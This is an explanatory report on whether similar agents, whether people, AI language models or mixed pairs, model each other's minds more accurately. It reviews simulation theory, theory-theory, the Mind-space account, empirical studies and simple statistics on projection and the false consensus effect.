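# Does similarity between agents make them better at modelling each other? People, AI systems and mixed pairs

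## What does it mean for one agent to model another, and for two agents to be similar?

Mentalising, also called theory of mind, is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants, feels or intends, and to use this to explain or predict their behaviour. People do this constantly, with uneven success. A common explanation is that the more alike two people are, the better they understand each other. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) write that the accuracy of a person's mentalising depends to a large degree on "how similar the other individual is".

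Their evidence concerns groups of people. They cite the argument that autistic and non-autistic people each have less trouble understanding members of their own group than members of the other. They also cite research in which people judged a character's beliefs faster and more accurately when the story used people and objects familiar from their own culture. They then note that an AI system has different sensors from a person, a very different "brain" and no need for food or water, so it lacks the common ground that any two humans share. They write that what holds between people "presumably" holds to some degree between people and AI systems too.

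Van der Meulen and colleagues report no experiment that tests this step, and even for autism they describe the benefit of similarity as presumed. If the presumption is right, a machine that reasons unlike people will model people poorly, and people will model it poorly too. Van der Meulen and colleagues see two solutions: people can learn how a particular system works, or designers can build systems that work as people do. They consider the second far harder.

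### What makes an inference accurate

Researchers have used many overlapping terms for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, asked a panel of researchers to agree on a vocabulary, and 90% accepted "mentalizing" as the general term. The panel would use "theory of mind" only for the everyday knowledge about minds that people draw on when they mentalize, but most writers treat the two terms as synonyms. In this report, the modeller is the agent that makes the inference, and the target is the agent it is about. Either can be a person or an AI system.

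Researchers disagree about whether AI systems can mentalise at all. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* that these systems build statistical models of human behaviour and understand nothing about mental states. The dispute has little bearing on accuracy, because a prediction about what a person will do is right or wrong regardless of what produced it.

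Attributing a mental state is also different from attributing the right one. Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019) find, in *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, that much of the research blurs this distinction. Someone who thinks a tired friend is bored has attributed a mental state, but the wrong one. Modelling accuracy is how closely the modeller's inference or prediction matches what the target thinks or does. To measure it, an experimenter needs to know the right answer.

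The Sally-Anne test, the best-known test in the field, can show that a child grasps the idea of a false belief, but it cannot show how well anyone reads a real mind. In the test, Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the ball to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The answer scored as correct is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the ball is still there. But Conway and colleagues point out that Sally may well go straight to the box if she is a suspicious person who expects Anne to steal from her. Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022), in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, conclude that because fictional characters have no mental states, an "accurate" answer about them can only be the answer most people give or the one the test's designers consider logical.

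The remedy is to ask real targets what they were thinking and feeling. The psychologist William Ickes developed a method in which the experimenter films a conversation, plays the film back to the target and stops it at intervals so that the target can write down what they were thinking and feeling at each point. Modellers then watch the film and write down their guesses at the same stops, and independent judges rate how well each guess matches the target's report. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, compare this with a method in which target and modeller each turn a dial to show how good or bad the target feels from moment to moment. They know of one study that scored people in both ways, and the two scores were uncorrelated. "Accuracy" evidently covers more than one skill, so a result from one method may not hold for another.

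Long and colleagues made the comparison numerical. They filmed eight people in mock job interviews and privately asked them, halfway through and at the end, questions such as how well they thought they were doing. The candidates answered on a sliding scale from 0 to 100. Modellers later watched the films and estimated the candidates' answers on the same scale, so the error was the difference between the two numbers. If a candidate gave herself 40 and a modeller guessed 70, the error was 30 points.

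Reports can also be wrong, because people may misremember or misstate what they felt. An alternative is to score predictions of the target's behaviour, such as which option it picks or which answer it gives. Behaviour is the obvious standard when the target is an AI system, because the system's descriptions of its own states are open to doubt.

### Similar in what respect?

Two agents can be alike in some ways but not others, and studies of similarity have measured different things. The simplest measure is agreement in opinion. In *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, Payne, Bird and Catmur (2025) had participants rate political and social statements on a five-point scale and compared each rating with that of a real survey respondent. The respondent counted as "in-group" if the two ratings differed by at most one point, and as "out-group" otherwise. The same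 two people could therefore count as similar on one statement and dissimilar on the next.

Agents can also be similar in experience. Two women who have each just had a first baby share an important experience even if they vote for opposing parties. People who belong to the same group, such as a nationality or culture, usually share some experience, but not always. Agents can also be similar in ability, as two chess players of equal strength are. People and AI systems often differ in ability, and a machine may easily answer a question that most students get wrong.

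Two agents are structurally similar to the extent that they process information in the same way, from what they pick out and how they store it to the steps they take from a question to an answer. Two copies of the same computer program are structurally identical. Structural similarity is hard to observe in people, so researchers rely on indirect signs such as patterns of brain activity.

Separating these kinds of similarity makes the difference between people and machines look larger. The people in the cultural studies differ in group and experience but have the same senses and the same sort of brain, whereas the differences that van der Meulen and colleagues stress in AI systems are structural. Autism may come closer to a structural difference among people, which is one reason the evidence on it gets so much attention. *Social Understanding beyond the Familiar*, a study of sighted and visually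 impaired people, found that the difference in visual ability did not impede empathy or theory of mind. People who differ in one sense still share nearly everything else, so this finding does not settle the case of machines, but it is evidence that identical senses are not required.

Each of the five kinds of similarity can be actual or perceived. Actual similarity is how alike two agents are when measured, while perceived similarity is how alike one of them thinks they are. *Partner similarity and social cognitive traits predict social interaction success among strangers* (Dziura, Hosangadi and colleagues, 2023) measured both in 60 adults. Each participant spent an hour on a video call with a stranger, who was in fact one of eight trained assistants. For half of the call, they played a guessing game. The assistant knew the position of a hidden mark on a scale, say from hot to cold, and gave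 a clue, such as "salad" for a mark a little to the cold side of the middle. The participant then guessed where the mark was. Participants and assistants also watched the same twelve video clips in a brain scanner, at separate times, and the researchers correlated the activity of each pair across 268 brain regions.

Participants whose brain activity was more like their partner's guessed better. The evidence was moderate, with the results about three times as likely under a statistical model that included neural similarity as under one that left it out. How similar participants *felt* to their partner was uncorrelated with the neural measure, but very strongly predicted how highly they rated the conversation. Felt similarity is therefore a poor substitute for measured similarity, and people can enjoy a conversation without understanding each other accurately.

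### Answering as oneself and predicting someone else

Most of the AI systems in this area of research are language models, which are programs that developers train on a very large amount of text, nearly all of it written by people, to predict what comes next. Further training teaches them to answer questions and follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have also trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. These steps often read like a person thinking aloud. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes the process as an imitation of human step-by-step reasoning, and argues that it is real reasoning but not human-like. If that is right, human-sounding steps are weak evidence of structural similarity to people.

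There are two easily confused ways to ask whether such a system is "like" people. *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) uses this puzzle as an illustration: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? It costs 5 cents, because if its price in dollars is *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10. The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

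Resemblance is the match between a system's own answers and people's answers. Prediction, in the sense that matters for mentalising, is the match between the answers the system expects people to give and the answers they actually give. For example, an AI system might say that the ball costs 5 cents, but that someone in a hurry would probably say 10 cents. Its own answer differs from the typical human one, but its prediction is correct. A system could also do the reverse, answering 10 cents itself but predicting that people would give some other figure.

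Language models' resemblance to people can also change quickly from one model to the next. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) gave language models puzzles of this type and found that some earlier models made the same intuitive mistakes as people, but GPT-4 did not. The finding does not show whether GPT-4 was any worse at predicting these mistakes in others.

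*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the distinction in an experiment on exam questions whose difficulty for real students was known. More than 20 models sat the exams as "actors", and the researchers used their mistakes to work out which questions were hard for machines. The same models then acted as "observers", seeing each question with its correct answer and estimating how hard students would find it. These estimates tracked the students' difficulties only weakly, but the models' own mistakes tracked them even less well, so judging the models' grasp of students from their mistakes alone would have underrated it.

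Both quantities also differ from skill at a task, which is not a reliable sign of how well a model predicts the people who do that task. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested seven freely available models on a card-sorting task in which the player has to infer a rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Predictions were scored by averaging −log *p* over all choices, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the card a person actually chose, so lower is better. A model that gives the four options equal probability scores log 4, or 1.386. Nox, the model that played best, scored 1.552, which is worse than that. Minitaur, which was trained on records of human choices, predicted best, but its score of 1.344 was only slightly better than equal probabilities would give. On another task, about when to explore and when to stick with a known reward, Nox was best at both playing and predicting.

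### Four explanations for the same result

If an experiment finds that similar agents make more accurate inferences about each other, the similarity itself may be the cause. The modeller's mind may work enough like the target's to serve as a model of it. But similar agents tend to have other things in common, and any of these could produce the same result.

Familiarity is the most obvious alternative explanation. People spend most of their time with people like themselves, and Conway and colleagues propose that experience adjusts a person's mental map of how minds vary to fit the minds that person has met. If so, a stranger from your own town is easy to read because you have known many people like him. Some of the evidence that van der Meulen and colleagues cite fits familiarity better than similarity: people who grew up with two or more cultures are better at reading people from other cultures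 in general. To separate the two explanations, researchers need modellers who know a kind of mind well but don't have it themselves, or who have it but have never met anyone else who does.

The amount of data a modeller has about the target is a separate factor, because a modeller can acquire data without ever meeting anyone. Some of this data is about groups. In *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy*, 161 people inferred the thoughts of new mothers, and their guesses were more often right when they fitted the stereotype of a new mother, especially if the mother's actual thoughts were stereotypical too. Other data is about one individual. Payne and colleagues told participants when they had misjudged a particular respondent's views and what the respondent really believed. Participants became more accurate about that respondent, whether in-group or out-group, but not about other members of the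 same group. When language models model people well, the amount of data is an especially important explanation to consider, because they have taken in more human writing than any person could read, even if they process it differently.

The last explanation is projection, the habit of predicting that others will think or do what one would think or do oneself. In 1931, Daniel Katz, Floyd Allport and Margaret Jenness reported that students who admitted to cheating in exams thought cheating far more common than other students did (recounted in Kenny, 2021). *Accuracy and bias in the perception of the partner* (Kenny and Acitelli, 2001), a study of 238 couples, notes that a bias of this sort can sometimes lead to accuracy. Projection gives the right answer whenever the target happens to agree with the modeller. A modeller who always predicts their own answer will be right 80% of the time about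 someone who shares 80% of their answers, and 40% of the time about someone who shares 40%, with no insight into either person. Detecting projection therefore requires looking beyond overall accuracy to the questions on which modeller and target differ, where pure projection is always wrong.

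## Why would similarity make another mind easier to model?

In 1986 two philosophers, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, independently proposed that people understand others by using their own minds as a working model. If this idea, called simulation theory, is right, similarity should help, because a model is only useful if it works like the original. The main rival is "theory-theory", according to which people apply a body of knowledge about how minds work. Mind-space, a newer proposal, describes how people might organise that knowledge.

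### Using one's own mind as the model

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, explain simulation with an analogy. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or test a model plane in a wind tunnel. Someone who wants to predict another person can likewise use their own mind as a model. Stich and Nichols are critics of simulation theory, but Alvin Goldman, one of its leading defenders, wrote in *In defense of the simulation theory* (1992) that their description was mostly faithful to his 1989 version.

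In ordinary life, a person's beliefs and desires feed into a decision-making system, and the person acts on the decision that comes out. A modeller who simulates someone else goes through these steps:

1. The modeller disconnects the decision-making system from action, or takes it "off-line".
2. The modeller feeds in pretend beliefs and desires, chosen to match the target's.
3. The system reaches a decision in its usual way.
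4. The modeller attributes the decision to the target instead of acting on it.

*Folk Psychology as Simulation* (Gordon, 1986) includes an example about predicting yourself. To find out what you would do if you believed there was a burglar in the basement, you pretend there is one and see what you decide. To predict your neighbour, you would do the same after adjusting for any differences between you, such as her large dog.

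People can also use simulation to explain what someone has already done. Suppose a stranger in a restaurant addresses you in a foreign language. You look for beliefs and desires that would have led you to do the same. Perhaps he thinks it is the only language you speak, or he wants to impress you. Several explanations usually fit, and Gordon and Goldman both hold that people then choose the one that seems most natural to them. Gordon calls this the "principle of least pretending". Modellers therefore assume that the target shares their own beliefs unless something about the target doesn't fit.

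According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, Goldman also counts automatic mirroring of other people's states as simulation, and calls it "low-level" to distinguish it from consciously putting oneself in someone's place.

The accuracy of deliberate simulation depends on structural similarity. Let *D* be the process that turns beliefs *b* and desires *w* into a decision. The target decides *D*<sub>target</sub>(*b*, *w*). The modeller works out *D*<sub>modeller</sub>(*b′*, *w′*), where *b′* and *w′* are guesses at the target's beliefs and desires. The two results will reliably agree only if the guesses are good and the two versions of *D* work alike. Learning more about the target's opinions improves the guesses but does not change *D*<sub>modeller</sub>.

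When one person simulates another, differences of opinion are a smaller obstacle than differences in reasoning. A socialist can simulate a conservative by pretending to hold conservative beliefs, as long as they both get from beliefs to decisions in the same way. She would do worse with someone who shared all her beliefs and desires but weighed them by a different process. *The Link between Social Cognition and Self-referential Thought* (Mitchell, Banaji and Macrae, 2005) quotes Heal's 1986 statement of this requirement, which is that the modeller has to assume that others "are like me in being thinkers", with the same basic cognitive capacities.

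Even the critics agree that people sometimes use themselves as models. The psychologist Paul Harris imagined asking someone to predict which sentences other English speakers had judged ungrammatical. The obvious method is to read each sentence and notice how it sounds. It would be strange if people had one grammar for their own judgements and another for predicting everybody else's. Stich and Nichols add in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997) that Stich can predict Nichols's answer to 123 + 456 + 789 by doing the sum himself, because he thinks they are about equally good at arithmetic.

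The modeller doesn't have to pretend in these cases, because they face the same problem as the target. Stich and Nichols doubt the more ambitious claim that people predict decisions by running their own decision-making on beliefs and desires they don't have. Most everyday predictions would need this kind of pretending, such as imagining the loss of your own house to predict how Martha will react to losing hers.

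### Applying a theory of minds

According to theory-theory, people predict and explain behaviour using stored information about how minds work. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1995) compare this information to the everyday "folk physics" with which people predict how ordinary objects move. They use "theory" very loosely, so the information may consist of rules of thumb or typical cases, it may be wrong, and people may be unable to put it into words.

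Someone who predicts others by applying a learned theory doesn't need to resemble them, just as nobody needs to resemble a ball to predict where it will land. Similarity could still help indirectly, through familiarity, because a theory learned mostly from similar people will fit similar people best.

Goldman objected that the principles of this supposed theory should be easy to state if people use them constantly, yet philosophers who try to write them down produce only a few, and these are vague or inaccurate. Stich and Nichols reply that linguists have not written a complete grammar of any language, although speakers clearly know one. Gordon argued that simulation is the simpler account, because a person's own reasoning already follows whatever rules a theory of reasoning would have to contain. But simulation needs extra mechanisms to supply pretend beliefs and keep the resulting decisions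 from turning into actions, so this argument does not settle much either.

### Mistakes that a simulator should not make

Stich and Nichols looked for a case where the two accounts predict different results. A model plane in a wind tunnel responds to turbulence even if the engineer has never heard of it. Similarly, if human decision-making has an unsuspected quirk, a person who simulates others has the quirk too, so their predictions should reflect it. A person who relies on a theory will miss any quirk that the theory leaves out.

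People do seem to miss such quirks. In one experiment, shoppers compared identical garments and strongly preferred those furthest to the right. Few people who haven't heard of the result expect it. In another experiment, people bought one-dollar lottery tickets and the seller later tried to buy them back. Those who had been handed a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, while those who had picked their own asked for $8.67. Stich put the case to large classes of students, and almost none foresaw the difference.

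The lottery result is shaky, because the difference in price did not appear in four later experiments. It did appear in another study, where again the people asked to predict it failed to do so.

Harris replied that the students had simulated the wrong situation. He discussed experiments in which researchers persuaded participants that they had an unusual talent, such as telling real suicide notes from fake ones, and later revealed that the evidence was bogus. Many participants went on believing they had the talent. Someone who reads about such an experiment learns of the evidence and that it was bogus at almost the same time, whereas the participants had time to take the evidence seriously. Stich and Nichols gave a handful of students the two pieces of information separately, and most still predicted wrongly.

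They also cite a 1973 study by Günter Bierbrauer, who re-enacted Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience, in which an experimenter instructs people to give a stranger electric shocks. Observers watched one participant obey up to the maximum shock, but still greatly underestimated how many others would obey, even when they had played the participant's part themselves.

George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler let people examine a coffee mug, asked them to imagine owning it, and had them predict the lowest price they would accept for it. Shortly afterwards, the same people received a mug and an offer to buy it, and they wanted more than they had predicted. The modeller and the target were almost identical, since they were the same person a few minutes apart. This similarity was not enough for an accurate prediction, whether people were simulating or theorising, because imagining that they owned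 a mug did not affect them in the same way as owning one.

Heal offered a different defence in 1996, limiting simulation to transitions between thoughts that make sense given their content, as when someone believes that the shop shuts at five and decides to leave at four. Being swayed by a garment's position on a table is not such a transition, so a simulator has no reason to reproduce it. Stich and Nichols call this restriction unprincipled. If Heal is right, though, two minds that share a way of reasoning can use it to follow each other's arguments and plans, but not to predict the irrational quirks they also share.

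Heal also showed that a modeller's false beliefs can spoil a simulation by supplying the wrong pretend inputs, causing a mood that distorts the reasoning, or leading the modeller to reject a correct result. Stich and Nichols accepted this. Their later paper *Rethinking Co-cognition* confirms that both sides had stopped using sensitivity to the modeller's beliefs to choose between the accounts. Heal had conceded, however, that mere ignorance of a quirk should not spoil a properly set-up simulation. The failures above therefore still count against the broad version of simulation theory, unless its defenders can say exactly which inputs were wrong.

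### Placing another mind on a map

Conway and colleagues argue that both accounts leave out how minds differ. The same situation produces different thoughts in an optimist and a pessimist, so a modeller needs to know what kind of mind the target has. They propose that people represent minds in a "Mind-space", by analogy with a well-established theory of how people recognise faces. Each dimension of the space is a way minds vary, such as suspiciousness, memory or intelligence, and each mind has a position on every dimension. The dimensions can be correlated. If a modeller has found that suspicious people tend to be aggressive, evidence that someone is suspicious also raises the modeller's estimate of that person's aggression.

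An inference then takes two steps. The modeller first uses what the target has said or done to locate the target in the space. The modeller then estimates *P*(*m* | *s*, *x*), the probability of each mental state *m* given the situation *s* and the target's location *x*. The modeller can make mistakes at either step. A modeller may misjudge how forgetful Walter is, or may judge this correctly but be wrong about what forgetful people tend to believe.

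How much it helps to know what a particular person's mind is like depends on the situation. If a bear is chasing someone, almost anyone can tell what that person is feeling. If Walter left some chocolate in the cupboard yesterday, whether he will look for it there depends a good deal on how forgetful he is.

The example of suspicious Sally from the previous section shows how a modeller's own history affects their predictions. Suppose Alan has met a normal range of people and knows nothing about Sally. He assumes she is averagely suspicious and expects her to look in the basket, where she left her ball. If he learns that she is very suspicious, he moves her along that dimension and expects her to think that Anne may have taken the ball. Beth grew up among untrustworthy people, so the average in her Mind-space is more suspicious than the true average. She expects Sally to suspect Anne even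 without knowing anything about Sally. A standard test would count Beth's answer as wrong, although she made the same kind of inference as Alan from a different sample of minds.

When Alan and Beth know nothing about the target, they both fall back on an average mind, whereas a simulator would fall back on their own. An average can be a good guide. In the 1940s, Rosalind Dymond tested empathy by asking people who had just met to rate themselves and each other on traits such as self-confidence, and to guess each other's ratings. Critics pointed out that people could do well without any insight into their partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* explains that someone who thinks Harvard graduates are self-confident will score well with a Harvard graduate if the stereotype is true.

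Long and colleagues tested Mind-space with their films of mock job interviews. 55 participants estimated what the interviewers and candidates were thinking and judged their personalities, which the researchers had measured by questionnaire. Errors about personality were associated with errors about mental states. On average, overrating a trait by one point on a five-point scale raised the error about a mental state by only 0.89 points out of 100, but this average combines larger effects in opposite directions. For instance, a modeller who overrates a candidate's nervousness might expect her to report more anxiety and less confidence. When participants changed their minds about someone's personality, they also tended to revise their guesses about that person's thoughts.

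These results support the idea that people use a target's traits to infer mental states. They don't exclude simulation, because a simulator could use the same traits to choose better pretend inputs.

### When one's own mind is a good model

In the Mind-space account, people can still use themselves as a guide. They have far more information about their own mental states than about anyone else's, so they know their own region of Mind-space in the most detail. If they place a target in the same region, they can draw on this experience.

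Using your own reactions to predict someone else's works only if you judge correctly how the target compares with other people and how you do. Conway and colleagues call the second ability metacognitive accuracy. Someone who knows they are average can use their own reactions to predict a stranger they know nothing about, but someone who knows they are unusual should use them only to predict people who are unusual in the same way.

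Poor self-knowledge causes people to misread both those they wrongly think are like them and those who actually are. A very anxious man might believe that he is no more anxious than most people. He would then have stored his own reactions at the middle of the anxiety dimension, so he would expect ordinary strangers to worry as much as he does. When he met someone as anxious as he is, he may correctly place her near the top of the dimension. But he wouldn't use his own reactions to predict hers, even though they would fit, because he has stored them at the middle.

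On this account, similarity can help because of what the modeller has already learned. They have observed their own mind closely for a lifetime, and what they learned applies to similar minds. A simulator benefits from similarity even without having learned anything, because the machinery it shares with the other mind produces the answer.

### Likeness or exposure?

The two accounts disagree most clearly about a modeller who has long experience of minds unlike their own, such as a nurse who has cared for people with schizophrenia for twenty years but has never had the condition. If she relies on simulation, experience will help her guess what her patients believe and want, but she still has to run those guesses through her own way of reasoning. If her reasoning differs from theirs, some errors should remain. On the Mind-space account, she can learn directly which thoughts tend to occur in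 which situations, and with enough exposure she could come to read her patients well. This kind of learning doesn't require the modeller to think like the target, so in principle a machine could do it too.

The reverse case, someone who has schizophrenia but has never met anyone else who does, is a less useful test. Simulation theory implies that this person has an advantage in modelling others with the condition. So does Mind-space, if the person has good self-knowledge, because they have plenty of relevant data from their own mind.

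Conway and colleagues also expect that adjusting to a new population will make people a little worse at reading minds from the old one. They base this on face recognition, where people who learn to tell apart faces from another ethnic group become slightly worse at recognising faces from their own, presumably because one mental map now has to represent both. Simulation theory gives no reason to expect such a loss, since meeting unfamiliar people does not change how the modeller's own reasoning works. Exposure can also mislead people if the person they learned from was atypical. For example, a child whose depressed parent had thoughts unusual even among depressed people may later misread others with depression, despite correctly recognising that they are depressed.

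People may well mix the methods, which makes these predictions harder to test. In an example from Stich and Nichols, set in the 1990s, someone is asked to predict who Stich would think was president if he learned that Bill Clinton had died. The modeller might use a theory of how people draw conclusions, but rely on similarity for the rest by assuming that Stich shares their other beliefs, such as that Al Gore is vice president.

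### Do people simulate some targets and not others?

If people use themselves as models of others, it would make sense to do so mainly with people they consider similar to themselves. Mitchell and colleagues looked for signs of this by scanning the brains of 18 participants as they viewed photographs of strangers' faces. The participants judged either how pleased each person was to be photographed or how symmetrical the face was. Afterwards they rated how similar to themselves each stranger seemed.

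The researchers concentrated on the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, an area low down behind the forehead that is also active when people think about their own personalities and feelings. When participants judged how pleased a stranger was, this area was more active the more similar the stranger seemed. When they judged symmetry, similarity made no difference. This fits the idea that people consult themselves about similar others, but the evidence is indirect, because activity in an area associated with self-reflection does not prove that someone is simulating. Mitchell and colleagues also did not test accuracy by comparing the judgements with how pleased the strangers had really been, and they measured only perceived similarity, based on a photograph.

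In *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, Schurz, Kogler and colleagues (2015) recorded 24 students' brain activity while showing them pairs of colours. They asked which colour the participants preferred, which a typical student of their own sex would prefer, and which a typical retired person of the opposite sex would prefer. Participants' predictions matched their own choices more often for the typical student than for the retired person. Areas in the middle of the brain linked to thinking about oneself were also more active for the typical student, but other areas showed a pattern that the researchers attribute to theorising. They conclude that people draw on their own minds and theorise at the same time. The targets were types rather than real people, so the researchers could not check whether the predictions were accurate.

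The clearest behavioural evidence comes from *Explicit Mentalizing Mechanisms and Their Adaptive Role in Memory Conformity* (Wheeler, Allan and colleagues, 2013). The researchers told 102 students that they would get to know two anonymous partners, "Bear" and "Tiger", through their opinions. A computer simulated both partners. Over 20 statements, such as "I believe that eating meat is morally questionable", one partner agreed with the student 75% of the time and the other disagreed 75% of the time. The students then predicted each partner's opinion on ten new statements and, at the end of the session, gave their own.

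On average, 7.61 of a student's ten predictions about the similar partner matched the student's own opinions, compared with 5.08 for the dissimilar partner, where chance would give 5. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that the students simulated only the similar partner.

The students had a good reason to treat the partners differently, since they had just seen one partner agree with them most of the time. They made less use of what they had seen of the other partner, who disagreed with them three times out of four. If that pattern continued, a student who always predicted the opposite of their own opinion would be right 75% of the time and have a matching score of zero. The students as a group did not do this. Individual scores did vary more than coin-tossing would produce, with a standard deviation of 2.16 against about 1.58, so some students may have predicted the opposite of their own opinions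 while others assumed the partner shared them.

A high matching score doesn't prove simulation either. A student who noticed that the similar partner held liberal views could have predicted more liberal views from general knowledge, which would have matched the student's own if the student was also liberal. The scores also can't show that the students understood the similar partner better, because the computer had no opinions on the ten new statements and so no prediction could be right or wrong.

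## How good a guide to another agent is one's own response?

Someone who simulates a target without adjustment and someone who assumes that everybody thinks alike will both predict that the target will respond as they themselves would. How useful this prediction is depends on how closely the predictor's and target's responses are correlated, and can be calculated with simple statistics.

### Copying, guessing the average, or something in between

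Suppose a psychologist asks people to rate how much criticism hurts them, from 0 to 100. The average answer is 50, and the modeller's own answer is 80. The modeller has to predict a target's answer, knowing only these two numbers and how similar the modeller and target tend to be. The modeller could guess the average, copy their own answer, or choose a number in between.

Let *X* be the modeller's response and *Y* the target's. Assume that both have the same mean μ and the same variance σ², which is the average squared distance from the mean. Let ρ be the correlation between them across many pairs of the same kind. It is 1 if the two always respond alike and 0 if one response is no guide to the other. The modeller predicts

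μ + *w*(*X* − μ),

where *w* is the weight they give to their own departure from the average. The expected squared error is

σ²(1 − 2*w*ρ + *w*²) = σ²[(1 − ρ²) + (*w* − ρ)²].

Guessing the mean (*w* = 0) gives an error of σ², and copying oneself (*w* = 1) gives 2σ²(1 − ρ), so copying beats guessing the mean only if ρ is greater than one half. The error is smallest when *w* = ρ, which gives σ²(1 − ρ²).

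With σ² = 1, the errors for a similar and a dissimilar target are:

| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the mean | 1 | 1 |
| Copy one's own response | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Best weighting | 0.36 | 0.96 |

Copying one's own response works nearly as well as the best weighting when the target is similar, but much worse than guessing the mean when the target is dissimilar. This is because a modeller's response reflects their own peculiarities as well as what they share with the target, and a modeller who copies it attributes both to the target. The modeller who answered 80 should predict 74 for the similar target and 56 for the dissimilar one.

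Modellers' perceived similarity to another agent influences how much weight they give their own responses, but their actual similarity determines how much they should give. A mismatch adds (*w* − ρ)² to the error. With a weight of 0.8 and a correlation of only 0.2, the error is 0.96 + 0.36 = 1.32, and guessing the mean would have been better. With a weight of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8, the error is 0.72, twice the minimum possible.

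### How quickly data can replace similarity

Now suppose the modeller also has ten observations of the target. Each is the target's usual response plus random noise with a variance of 1, so a single observation is quite unreliable. The modeller's own response leaves a variance of 1 − ρ² in what they know about the target. If responses and noise are normally distributed, the best combination of *n* observations with the modeller's own response has an expected squared error of

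1 / [1/(1 − ρ²) + *n*].

With ten observations, the expected squared error is about 0.078 for the similar target and 0.091 for the dissimilar one. The error for the dissimilar target is now only about 1.2 times as large, compared with 2.7 times without data. On the 100-point scale, if the standard deviation is 20 points for both people and noise, the typical error falls from 12.0 to 5.6 points for the similar target and from 19.6 to 6.0 points for the dissimilar one.

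A correlation of 0.8 between a modeller's responses and the target's reduces error slightly less than two observations of the target do. A modeller with that correlation and no observations has an error of 0.36, compared with 0.33 for one who has observed the target twice but whose own responses are no guide to the target's. The calculation is the same whether the modeller is a person or a machine.

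Some evidence suggests that knowing a person can help in judging them, apart from any effect of similarity. In *Effect of Acquaintanceship on Accuracy of Person Perception*, participants each chose an acquaintance and a stranger to judge. They judged the acquaintance more accurately, although the two targets did not differ significantly in similarity to the participant.

These results depend on several assumptions:

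- **The observations are informative.** If the noise variance is 10 instead of 1, the error after ten observations is still 1.9 times as large for the dissimilar target. If the observations share a bias, as when the modeller only ever sees the target at work, the bias remains however many there are.
- **The observations concern the response the modeller wants to predict.** Ten remarks about films reveal little about how someone would cope with losing a job. In unfamiliar situations, the modeller's own response may be the best evidence available.
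- **The two agents have the same average response.** If their averages differ by one standard deviation, the error from copying a target with ρ = 0.8 rises from 0.40 to 1.40.
- **The modeller knows the relevant quantities and uses them well.** People often don't. According to *Why it is so hard to predict our partner's product preferences*, people who received information about their partner's attitudes took it in but failed to use it.
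- **Similarity does not affect how well the modeller reads the observations.** Suppose the noise variance is 1 for a similar modeller but 4 for a dissimilar one, who more often misunderstands what the target says and does. After ten observations, the dissimilar modeller's error is 3.6 times as large, so data have increased the advantage of similarity.

The last assumption matters most to the question of whether similar agents model each other better. If similarity helps only by making one's own response a better first guess, it will soon become unimportant as data about the other agent accumulate, but it could keep mattering if it also helps people interpret what they observe.

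Normality is less important. Without it, the same errors apply to the best linear weighting, although a more complicated rule might do better. The threshold of one half applies only to squared error. For yes-or-no questions scored as right or wrong, the threshold depends on how common each answer is. If 70% of people say yes, always guessing yes is right 70% of the time. Copying one's own answer is right 58% of the time when the two people's answers are uncorrelated, and is right more often than always guessing yes once the correlation exceeds about 0.29.

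### The false consensus effect

People tend to base their predictions of others on themselves. For *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sign, which read "Eat at Joe's" for half of them and "Repent" for the other half. Each student privately agreed or refused, then estimated how many of their peers would agree. Those who agreed estimated 62% on average, and those who refused estimated 33%. Similar differences appeared on more mundane matters. For example, students who preferred brown bread thought that 52.5% of students preferred it, while students who preferred white bread thought that 37.4% preferred brown.

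The effect is that people who make a choice think it is more common than other people do, but they don't necessarily overestimate it. When students were asked to wear a sign that read "Eat at Joe's", 70% agreed, but those who agreed guessed that only 61% would.

The two groups' estimates can't both be right, and many psychologists took this as evidence of faulty reasoning. Robyn Dawes disputed the inference in 1989. He restates his argument in *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999), using a bag of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. If two people each draw one chip, the one who draws blue should estimate a higher share of blue chips than the one who draws red. If one draw shouldn't change an estimate, neither should the next, and even a sample of 100,000 would be worthless. A student's own decision about the sign is also a sample of one, and Dawes sees no reason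 why it should be less informative than the previous participant's.

A sample of one can justify a large difference between people's estimates. If all proportions are equally likely beforehand, someone who has drawn *n* chips, *k* of them blue, should estimate the share of blue chips at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is 2/3 after one blue chip and 1/3 after one red chip, a gap of 33 percentage points. The gap between the two groups of Stanford students was 29 points. Students could therefore have reached such estimates by sound reasoning if they knew nothing else about their peers, but they presumably did know something, which should have narrowed the gap.

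Dawes also gives a miniature example. Three people answer two questions, and one of them says yes to one question while two say yes to the other. You are one of the three, and you know these totals but not which question you are looking at. If you said yes, the chance that it is the more popular question is 2/3, so your best estimate of the share who said yes is

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

If you said no, it is 4/9. These estimates have an average squared error of 2/81 (0.025), compared with 1/36 (0.028) for always guessing one half. This small gain comes entirely from consulting your own answer.

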